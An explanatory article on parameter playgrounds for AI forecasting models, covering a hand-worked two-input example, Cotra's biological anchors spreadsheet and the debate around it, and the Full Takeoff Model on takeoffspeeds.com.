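# Interactive parameter playgrounds for AI forecasting models

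## What a forecasting playground is, with a two-input example worked by hand

AI forecasting models estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the coding at an AI company, and how fast research or the economy will move once they do. Some research groups publish their model with a parameter playground, a public interface where readers can change the model's inputs and see how its outputs change. For example, a reader who thinks the estimate for chip production is too optimistic can enter a lower figure and see how much later the predicted date is.

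These pages have boxes or sliders that already hold numbers, and charts that redraw when a reader changes one. Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, coded the site takeoffspeeds.com. It has a form for the inputs, graphs of the main variables, summary tables and four ready-made reports, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The playground for GATE, a later Epoch AI model, had a mode for comparing two settings and over forty inputs, by the count in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

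Four tools of this kind matter most for AI forecasting:

- The biological anchors spreadsheet goes with a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI to match the human brain, and from that a date. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* the blogger Scott Alexander calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, though he no longer finds its central date, in the 2050s, plausible.
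- takeoffspeeds.com runs the Full Takeoff Model of Tom Davidson, who wrote it at the funder Open Philanthropy. It covers the stretch from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.
- GATE is a model of the world economy in which investment in AI automates work and the extra output pays for more investment.
- The AI Futures Model, at aifuturesmodel.com, comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that runs on donations and grants. It gives dates for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human coders of an AI project, and for the superintelligence that may follow.

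### Inputs, equations and what comes out

A parameter is a number that a model takes as given, such as how long AI capability takes to double. The model's structure is the set of equations that connect the parameters to the outputs, and sliders normally don't change it.

A research note from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, illustrates the difference. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 and changes some of the equations. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default), so AI does all the coding at some level of capability. In METR's version, the share of AI research that AI can do approaches 100%, but the equation keeps it below 100% at every setting of the eight inputs.

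Some playgrounds have a switch that changes part of the model's structure, so the line between inputs and structure is not always clear. In GATE, workers whose tasks AI takes over normally move at once to tasks AI cannot yet do. An add-on replaces that equation with one in which no worker ever moves. Epoch AI considers neither case realistic and offers them as two extremes.

A visitor can learn very little about the equations by looking at the page. An Epoch AI staff member asked Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to rebuild the GATE playground from the paper and the original website. The copy had working inputs and attractive charts, but its figures for economic growth were far below the real model's.

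A default is a parameter's value when the page opens, and a preset is a named set of values that a reader can load at once. For example, a button marked "slow progress" might both lengthen the doubling time and cut investment. The GATE playground opened with defaults that its makers justified in an appendix to the paper *GATE* (2025). Other defaults have less support. METR describes its input ranges as basically educated guesses, which its researcher took from other models and from asking around. AI Futures Project similarly acknowledges in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that only some of the values rest on data and the rest are intuition.

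A playground produces a conditional forecast, meaning what would follow if the model's equations and the chosen parameter values were right. Epoch AI used the term in its documentation for the GATE playground and warned readers not to treat the outputs as its own forecasts. GATE finds its answer by a numerical search that can fail for some settings, so Epoch AI also advised anyone with a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result changed sharply.

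An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's own view after adjusting the model's output for what the model leaves out. It can differ from the model's output by years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the statistical appendix to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when an AI will match the best engineer at a leading AI company on any coding task, while working much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models gave Eli Lifland a median of 2027, but his all-things-considered median was 2030.

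One setting of the inputs yields one date, which hides how unsure the modeller is about each number. A Monte Carlo run shows that uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges, which produces a spread of dates. One of the ready-made reports on takeoffspeeds.com summarises 10,000 such draws. METR's model, for example, draws the share of AI research that AI could already do in January 2026 from a range of 25% to 50%.

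### A model with two inputs

An invented model small enough to work by hand illustrates most of what can happen on these pages. It outputs the number of months until AI can do a job that takes a person a year.

It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Suppose AI today has a time horizon of 16 hours and the milestone is 128 times as long, or 2,048 hours. That is about one working year, using Lifland and Jurkovic's figure of 2,000 hours per year. Since 2⁷ = 128, the horizon has to double seven times to reach the milestone.

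The first input, d, is the number of months a doubling takes. If every doubling takes equally long, the milestone arrives after 7 × d months, which is 28 months if d is 4 and 49 months if d is 7. Both values of d have some basis in measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's finding of a doubling time of roughly 7 months over 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, the latter from few data points, and they settled on 4.5 months. With only this input on the page, two people who agree about today's horizon and the target but disagree about the date must disagree about d.

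The second input, r, is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, and at r = 0.9 each takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic used r = 0.9 for the case in which progress speeds up by itself. Their main conceptual argument was that, for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. In a critique of their forecast, the blogger titotal doubted that this applies to AI, because AI learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. He also objected that the 10% looked arbitrary and that the original model attached no uncertainty to it.

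With both inputs, the first doubling takes d months, the second d × r, the third d × r², and so on up to the seventh, which takes d × r⁶. Multiplying that sum by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves

total time = d × (1 − r⁷) / (1 − r).

For r = 0.9, r⁷ is about 0.478 and the fraction is about 5.22, so the seven doublings together take about 5.22 times as long as the first one. With d = 4, the doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92, 2.62, 2.36 and 2.13 months. The total is about 21 months, compared with 28 months when the doubling time is constant.

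The same formula with 20 in place of 7 covers a much more distant target:

| First doubling, d (months) | Ratio, r | Months to 7 doublings | Months to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 28 | 80 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 49 | 140 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 21 | 35 |
| 5.37 | 0.9 | 28 | 47 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 37 | 61 |

A Monte Carlo run on this model might draw d evenly from between 4 and 7 and r evenly from between 0.9 and 1. For seven doublings, every result would lie between 21 and 49 months, with an average of about 33. That spread comes entirely from the ranges someone chose for d and r.

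### The same date from different beliefs

The table gives 28 months twice, once for a reader who expects steady, fast progress (d = 4, r = 1) and once for a reader who thinks progress is slower now but will speed up (d = 5.37, r = 0.9). Getting the same output from different parameter settings is called equifinality. For any ratio r, some value of d produces 28 months. At r = 0.8 that value is 7.09, so even a reader who insists on METR's slower long-run trend of about 7 months can arrive at the same date.

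Someone who reports "28 months" has therefore said little about what they believe. But the two settings give different time horizons after one year, 128 hours for d = 4 with r = 1 and about 85 hours for d = 5.37 with r = 0.9, so a good enough measurement then would favour one over the other. Past data may be too sparse to distinguish such settings. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and found a negligible difference in how well they matched. One, which has the shrinking doublings of the worked example, reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a time horizon of a few months. The two curves come from different equations, so strictly they differ in structure, and no slider on a page built around the first would produce the second.

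### When one input makes another irrelevant

Raising the target from 7 doublings of 16 hours to 20 brings it to almost 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 working years. The wait grows from 28 months to 80 at r = 1, but only from 21 months to 35 at r = 0.9.

This happens because rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings, n, rises, so the total approaches d / (1 − r), which for these values is 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. All possible doublings fit inside those 40 months, so the model produces an infinite time horizon by month 40. At r = 0.9, changing the target from one year to ten thousand years therefore moves the date by less than 20 months. The starting point also matters less. If AI's horizon today were 1 hour instead of 16, the four extra doublings would add 16 months at r = 1 and under 7 months at r = 0.9.

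titotal found the same property in Lifland and Jurkovic's published model, where the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tested it by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved only to 2035, and it could move that far because the authors gave more than half of the probability to cases without shrinking doublings. titotal grants that an eventual infinity does not by itself discredit a curve, which might still serve as an approximation over a few years. The harm is to a reader who moves the starting horizon, sees the date barely change, and concludes that present-day capability hardly matters. That conclusion would be a fact about r.

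The same interaction affects the search for a crux, a belief that two people disagree on and that would move one of them towards the other's conclusion if it changed. Suppose Ana uses a doubling time of d = 4 months and a ratio of r = 0.9, while Ben uses d = 7 and r = 1. For seven doublings, Ana's date is 21 months away and Ben's is 49. Adopting Ben's doubling time would move Ana to 37 months, and adopting his ratio would move her only to 28, so the doubling time is the bigger crux. For twenty doublings, Ana's date is 35 months away and Ben's is 140. Ben's doubling time would now move Ana to 61 months and his ratio would move her to 80, so the ratio is the bigger crux. The bigger crux changed because the target did, even though Ana and Ben agree on the target and neither changed their mind about d or r.

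### Two readings of the tools

On one reading, a playground shows which belief drives a forecast. The AI Futures Project makes this case for modelling in general. Its members form their views by weighing many considerations, and a model lets them do this openly instead of in their heads. They write, "If you disagree with our guesses, you can change them". METR's researcher traced his disagreement to one of its model's 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings get easier and so plays the same role as r. He found that changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to pin that number down, and he built METR's smaller model without it.

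On the other reading, a playground lets readers keep changing inputs until they like the result. titotal made a similar criticism of model-builders, warning that a complicated model which does not justify its complications risks "smuggling in the answer you want". A reader with sliders can do the same without writing code. The 21-year range that METR found also supports this reading, since a reader can get a date in the 2030s or the 2040s by changing a single number that current data do not settle. Because of equifinality, a reader who finds that number hard to defend can often reach the same date by changing a different one.

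A reader who chooses values on their merits and accepts the resulting date may finish with the same settings and chart as one who sees the date and goes back to change the values. Telling the two apart therefore requires evidence of how people use the tools, including which inputs they move, in what order, and whether they ever keep a result they dislike.

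## The biological anchors spreadsheet and the search for one deciding input

Ajeya Cotra released a draft of her report on biological anchors in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, along with a Python model and a spreadsheet version of the model. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that she had not settled many of the inputs and asked people not to share her charts in isolation.

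Cotra's report estimates when someone could first afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### From brains to a date

In Cotra's model, the training requirement is the amount of computation it would take to train transformative AI with the knowledge of 2020. It is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Nobody knew the number, so she built a probability distribution for it from several comparisons with biology.

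The lowest of these anchors is the computation one human brain performs while growing up. The highest is the computation performed by every brain in evolutionary history. To estimate it, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over a billion years, and that their brains on average performed no more computation than a nematode worm's. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The anchors in between are the computation needed to train a neural network the size of a human brain, which is greater if the AI has to practise on tasks that last months rather than seconds.

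According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. The median of the whole distribution was about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a trillion times the 10²³ or so used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

The other three inputs determine how fast AI projects close that gap. Computation gets cheaper, companies spend more on training, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and the number of operations needed to halve at a similar rate. Over 30 years each would halve twelve times, a factor of 4,096, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Higher spending could add up to five more, for a total of 12.2, so a project could afford the median requirement around 2050.

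For each year, the spreadsheet calculates the probability of transformative AI as the share of the compute requirement distribution at or below the amount of compute a project could pay for by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the report, gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A reader could change all four inputs, but only the training requirement was a distribution, so all of the spread in Cotra's dates came from it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her for entering the trends in prices and algorithms as single values.

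The equations stayed fixed, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, thought this excluded very few opinions. In a review posted under Cotra's announcement, he gave the example of someone who believes that AI is limited by data rather than computation. That person can put most of the probability on very high training requirements and replace the algorithm trend with a trend in data gathering. But the training requirement then combines views on data, missing ideas and computation, so two people who disagree about any of these will seem to disagree about one number.

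### Kokotajlo's question

Kokotajlo later recalled spending a few months reading and thinking about the report. He tried many settings in the spreadsheet, replacing Cotra's values with ones he found more plausible to see which changes moved the date most. Cotra expected computing prices to fall more slowly than in the past, but restoring the historical pace moved the median only to about 2045. Kokotajlo disagreed most with Cotra about how to spread probability over possible values of the training requirement.

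Kokotajlo dropped his other objections and wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOMs" stands for orders of magnitude. He asks readers to imagine that in 2016 all computers become a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that projects that used 10²³ FLOP in reality can use 10³⁵. The probability that transformative AI would then appear by the end of 2020 is the probability a reader should enter for a training requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP or less. Using a ruler on Cotra's chart, Kokotajlo estimated that her distribution implied about 50%. His own answer was 90%, and it would have been 99% if he had not allowed for other people's judgment and for things he might have missed.

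To explain his confidence he described five projects that such computers would allow:

- a game-playing AI the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of video games
- a huge language model that splits up tasks and hands the parts to copies of itself
- a simulated planet on which intelligence evolves
- engineering software that tests enormous numbers of designs in simulation
- a simulated brain, modelled loosely on a scan and improved by trial and selection

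Kokotajlo also estimated how far the disagreement moves the median year. Suppose a reader puts 80% of the probability at or below 10³⁵, where Cotra's distribution puts 50%. Every probability in that part then grows by a factor of 1.6. The year by which Cotra's spreadsheet gave a 30% chance, shortly after 2040, now has a 48% chance and is nearly the new median. Kokotajlo considered this estimate cautious because it leaves an implausibly sudden drop in probability just above 10³⁵.

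Kokotajlo had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%, but at first everyone who voted in the post's poll agreed with him. The poll is weak evidence of wider agreement, because the voters were readers of one forum who had just read his case. He later met a few people below 80%. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, put it at 65%, and Kokotajlo was struck by how much such a small difference changed the resulting dates.

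Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized the proposal to simulate a brain. He estimated that applying the same method to the worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly $3 of computation, and he knew of no one who had made it work. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since genes can specify each of 302 neurons but not each of the billions in a human brain. He still gave the brain simulation better than even odds, though he thought it the least promising of the five projects. Neither man wanted to read the worm research that might have settled the question. Shah doubted the other projects for reasons given in Cotra's report, namely that engineers rarely outdo evolution and that matching the brain with current technology might take more than twelve orders of magnitude more computation.

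Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, could not see how a system that plays games would transform the economy. Kokotajlo thought it could automate much of the economy and speed up AI research. He agreed that someone should write the argument out but had not made time for it. In 2023 he was still hoping for a vigorous debate about the five projects. The search produced a precise question and showed how many years the forecast could shift depending on the answer, but the question remains open because nobody can run the experiment.

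### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the method altogether. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imagined conversation with forecasters from several decades. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the human brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Moravec could chart only the available computing power, while the date also depends on what researchers know and on how much computation AI needs at each level of knowledge.

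He makes the same objection to Cotra, arguing that the developers of human-level AI will use computation in some way she has not imagined, so a figure taken from the brain is no guide to how much they will need. He compares relying on that figure to predicting that the first human-level AI will run on 20 watts because the brain does.

Yudkowsky also suggests, in a much smaller part of his essay, that the date was too convenient. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. When the imagined Open Philanthropy mentions the input for algorithms, Yudkowsky's character replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" produced thirty years so exactly. The reply is a jibe, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that Cotra adjusted a number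 to reach a date.

Astral Codex Ten reprints Ajeya Cotra's section on algorithms, where the main study she used found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because the study covered a narrow task with a clear benchmark that researchers could optimise directly. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in that step and expected many readers to change it. In a rough calculation where spending adds its five orders of magnitude evenly over 30 years, a halving time of 2.5 years gives a median date of 2049, and one of 16 months gives 2043.

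Yudkowsky had a more substantial complaint about the same input. By his calculation, Cotra's rate implied that algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any 2021 AI result with 50 times the computation, which he did not believe. He also thought that Cotra's several alternative calculations would make readers trust the whole exercise more than they should.

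Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route would become affordable, and Karnofsky treated that date as a soft upper limit because somebody might well have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. Yudkowsky had already addressed this argument in his essay. He doubted that the expensive route would work at all and expected scaled-up GPT models to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to those models probably would work, given decades of further innovation.

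Karnofsky replied to the Platt's law objection that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. This is good evidence against the idea that the method always yields thirty years. But if careful readers of one report can end up 25 years apart, their forecasts depend heavily on their own judgment. Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to push dates later than the report alone would suggest, because they thought a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

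### Cotra's revision and the input that was furthest off

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) reports that her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These were her all-things-considered views, and the earlier 2050 median had also been close to her view when she published the model.

Her three main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI, thought it more plausible that developers could train such an AI on short tasks, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The first two reduce the training requirement, which was the input Kokotajlo had singled out, so she had moved towards his view on it.

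A different input, algorithmic progress, was furthest off. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective drew on John Crox's 2025 check of the Full Takeoff Model, which compared that model's assumptions and Cotra's with Epoch AI's measurements. Both sets of assumptions were close on spending and computing prices, but they had algorithms becoming about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3 times. Cotra had written in her report that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

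The table shows how far each change moves the median. Kokotajlo got the second and third dates from the spreadsheet, and the last two come from the rough calculation above. The same calculation also gives 2045 for the second row.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | about 2050 |
| Computing prices fall at the historical pace | about 2045 |
| 80% probability on 10³⁵ FLOP or less | about 2040 |
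| Algorithms improve at the rate of the image-recognition study | about 2043 |
| Algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year | about 2036 |

Kokotajlo had missed this because he looked for the inputs on which he and Cotra differed. He expected slightly faster algorithmic progress than she did but mostly deferred to her, and comparing their inputs could not reveal an error they shared. Hobbhahn, who was not comparing himself with Cotra in this way, did predict that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, although he had two more years of data.

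Alexander judges the anchors fairly favorably. He thinks current AI has already ruled out the lowest of the brain-sized estimates, and he doubts that AI will need to train on tasks that last years. The most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, is near the middle of Cotra's range, so removing all the others barely changes the date. He also reports that nothing like the change of method Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026, though he gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that the date would be earlier than 2050.

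Faster growth has also made the training requirement matter less. At Cotra's rates, each order of magnitude of disagreement about the requirement moved the forecast by about two and a half years. Epoch AI has measured computation and algorithms together improving by a factor of 10.7 a year, which reduces that difference to about one year. By 2023 Kokotajlo's median for the requirement was 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5.5 orders of magnitude below Cotra's original one. That gap moves the forecast by more than 13 years at her rates and by between five and six at the measured ones.

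Forecasters still use a training requirement, but they no longer have to take it from biology. The Full Takeoff Model has one as an input, for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The original AI Futures Model has one for the Automated Coder, and according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its makers based the figure on METR's time horizon measurements. The figure is in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

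## takeoffspeeds.com, the interface to the Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's spreadsheet doesn't model how AI could speed up its own development. Even an AI that could do half of all research would not change its trends in prices, spending or algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy adds this effect. He used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, but raised it by one order of magnitude to represent AI that can do all cognitive tasks. From nearly the same starting point, he got a median date of 2043, compared with her 2053.

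Davidson mainly wanted to know how fast takeoff would be. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they tried. The world must also have enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who now do the work. AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Both thresholds describe what AI could do, and the model includes no delay between developing an AI and using it.

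### The loop

The model moves forward in small steps of time. Each step begins with the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would raise the total by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer increase its share of the world's chips.

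Effective compute then determines how many tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all cognitive tasks and 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of them. The first number is the training requirement, and the ratio between the two, 10⁴, is the FLOP gap.

AI that can do some tasks adds to the labour available for ordinary production, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the site, has a production function for each. More production raises world output, which increases the money available for chips. Research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better. The next time step therefore begins with more effective compute, which automates more tasks.

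Davidson also assumes that investment grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments "wake up" to its value. After that, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

The returns to software research determine how much progress this effort buys. If R is all the software research ever done, counted in units of effort, then

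software = Rˢ

up to a constant, where s is the returns parameter. Davidson set s to 1.25, so each doubling of R gives 1.25 doublings of software. He expected R to grow by about 25% a year after the wake-up, which means software would grow by 25 × 1.25 ≈ 31% a year and double every 2.2 years. For hardware the equivalent of s is about 5.

### What automating half the tasks does

To calculate how much partial automation helps, Davidson used a standard formula from growth economics, the constant-elasticity production function. In its simplest version, output is

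Y = (average over all tasks of xᵖ)^(1/p)

where x is the labour that goes into a task and p is a negative number. A negative p means that plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. If people spread their labour evenly, x is 1 everywhere and Y is 1.

Now let AI take over a share a of the tasks. People concentrate on the rest and put 1/(1 − a) into each of them. If AI only matches this on its own tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − a). If AI labour is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. That leaves

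Y = ((1 − a) × (1/(1 − a))ᵖ)^(1/p) = (1/(1 − a))^(1 − 1/p)

Davidson's best guess for p is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. The same formula applies to research if Y stands for the research done in a year.

The full model has additional constraints that slow growth. A fixed share of tasks needs machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, the equivalent constraint is the chips used to run experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional machines would raise world output only about sixfold, and hardware research about a hundredfold.

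The feedback shortens takeoff considerably. For a gap of four orders of magnitude, a simple calculation with human investment alone gives 8 years. Including the bottlenecks that this calculation ignores raises the figure to about 12 years, and adding the help from AI lowers it to about 5.

Once AI does all the research, s matters even more. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Then R grows at a rate proportional to Rˢ, and each doubling of software takes 2^((1 − s)/s) times as long as the one before. That ratio is 0.87 at s = 1.25 and 0.66 at s = 2.5. Doubling times also shrank in the two-input example, where the ratio was 0.9, but here the ratio follows from an assumption about research. The calculation leaves out the cost of experiments and the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel,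 both of which raise the ratio. Even with these included, Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress would accelerate in this way for several orders of magnitude.

### What the site offers

The playground on takeoffspeeds.com shows an input's meaning, best guess and justification, along with a conservative and an aggressive value. The delay between designing a chip and selling it, for example, has a best guess of 1 year, a conservative value of 2.5 years (the time to build a new factory) and an aggressive value of zero. The "best guess scenario" preset uses all of Davidson's preferred values.

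Readers seem to have found the playground helpful for understanding the model. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report was "fairly confused" by the summary until he tried the playground and read the longer version. In *GATE review*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the inputs of Epoch AI's later model somewhat less intuitive to set than those on takeoffspeeds.com.

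Two of the site's four reports are Monte Carlo runs. For each of 10,000 simulations, the program draws every parameter from between its conservative and aggressive values, with the best guess as the median. Davidson correlated some of the parameters, so fast growth in software research spending tends to come with fast growth in hardware research spending, and a high training requirement tends to come with a wide FLOP gap. If a draw implies that AI can already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or more than 5% of research tasks, the program redraws everything except the training requirement.

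The "aggressive" Monte Carlo run differs only in the distribution for the training requirement, which has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Run | Training requirement (FLOP) | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess values | 10³⁶ | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Monte Carlo, median | about 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Aggressive Monte Carlo, median | about 10³¹ | late 2033 | 1.7 years |

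The results vary widely around these medians. In the main run, a tenth of the simulations reach full automation before 2030. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a development copy of the report, gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100. Among the simulations that reach full automation, takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Davidson's own all-things-considered median for takeoff was 3 years, almost the same as the model's, but his range was wider. He gave a 10% chance to less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance to more than 20. He widened the range using his own judgment because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and the ordinary delays in gathering data and deploying AI.

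Users of the playground usually quote a default date of about 2040 instead of 2044, probably because of an option that lets a smaller AI make up for its size by thinking longer. Davidson found that including this option brought the best-guess date forward by about five years. The reviewer had complained that it was turned off, because the results depended so heavily on it.

The parameter-importance report ranks the inputs. As the code page for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* explains, the program moves one parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value, holds all the others at the best guess, and records how much the length of takeoff changes. Davidson's conclusion from this analysis puts the inputs in the following order:

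1. the training requirement
2. the FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

Epoch AI describes the analysis behind this report as superficial. It ranks inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff, so an input that shifts the date by a decade without changing the length would rank low. The ranking also depends on the best-guess values of the other inputs. The reviewer called this misleading if an input matters much more at some settings than at others. He asked for each input's average effect across many settings of the others, and for the effects of changing inputs in pairs.

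### Two inputs that have to move together

The training requirement and the FLOP gap have separate boxes in the playground, but together they fix the entire schedule of automation. In the model's code, the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks is the training requirement divided by the gap. For other shares, the requirement is divided by a fixed power of the gap. That power is about 1.36 for 5% of tasks and 1.5 for the point where automation starts from zero.

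The next table applies those formulas to three settings, with all values in FLOP. The middle column shows the effect of lowering only the requirement, to 3 × 10²⁹.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Requirement 10³⁶, gap 10⁴ | Requirement 3 × 10²⁹, gap 10⁴ | Requirement 3 × 10²⁹, gap 10² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 20% | 10³² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
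| Automation starts | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Davidson's report mentions a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that had already happened. In the middle column, AI would already have been doing more than 5% of tasks after a run that size, but Davidson put the true figure below 1%, judging by how little money AI was earning. By changing one belief, the reader has unintentionally implied something false about the present. Narrowing the gap to 10² removes the problem. The Monte Carlo program discards such combinations automatically, but in the playground the reader has to make this second change separately.

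With the training requirement fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but delays full automation, which most people don't expect. The delay occurs because if AI cannot do 20% of tasks until it can do nearly all of them, it has little time to help with the research. The reviewer found that this confusion kept coming up and wanted a warning wherever it might arise. The site's labels add to the confusion because "aggressive" means a faster takeoff, so an aggressive value for the gap makes the date of full automation later.

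A reader who thinks that only the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought would naturally raise the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and widen the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, which keeps the 20% threshold at 10³². But this lowers the thresholds below 20%, because they depend on powers of the gap greater than one. The 5% threshold drops from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. One critic who made this change found that the wake-up and the surge in investment came about two and a half years earlier, even though the change was meant to affect only the hardest tasks. He had to edit the code to prevent this shift.

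### Kokotajlo's recipe

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent months on Cotra's spreadsheet, was enthusiastic about the new site. He had also helped to explain it, having written most of the section on the framework in Davidson's introductory post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In a comment under the post he gave readers a recipe for reproducing his own view:

- Load the best-guess preset.
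- Change the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Optionally, change the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5.
- Optionally, change the FLOP gap from 10⁴ to 10².

With these settings, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The "singularity", by which he meant the point where the curves shoot upwards, came in mid-2028.

The first change probably accounts for most of the difference from 2040. Between the two Monte Carlo runs, lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brought the median date forward by almost ten years. Kokotajlo lowered it by 6.5 orders of magnitude, which at the same rate would bring the date forward by 12 or 13 years, to 2027 or 2028. Of the optional changes, higher returns to software bring the date forward and a narrower gap pushes it back.

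Kokotajlo gave a reason for each optional change. He thought a returns value of 2.5 fitted the evidence better than Davidson's 1.25. Davidson had halved the measured figure because algorithms for fully capable AI might improve more slowly. Kokotajlo narrowed the gap because a smaller training requirement probably comes with a smaller gap, a link Davidson had also built into the Monte Carlo run. Narrowing the gap makes the forecast date later, so Kokotajlo was not choosing values only to get an early date.

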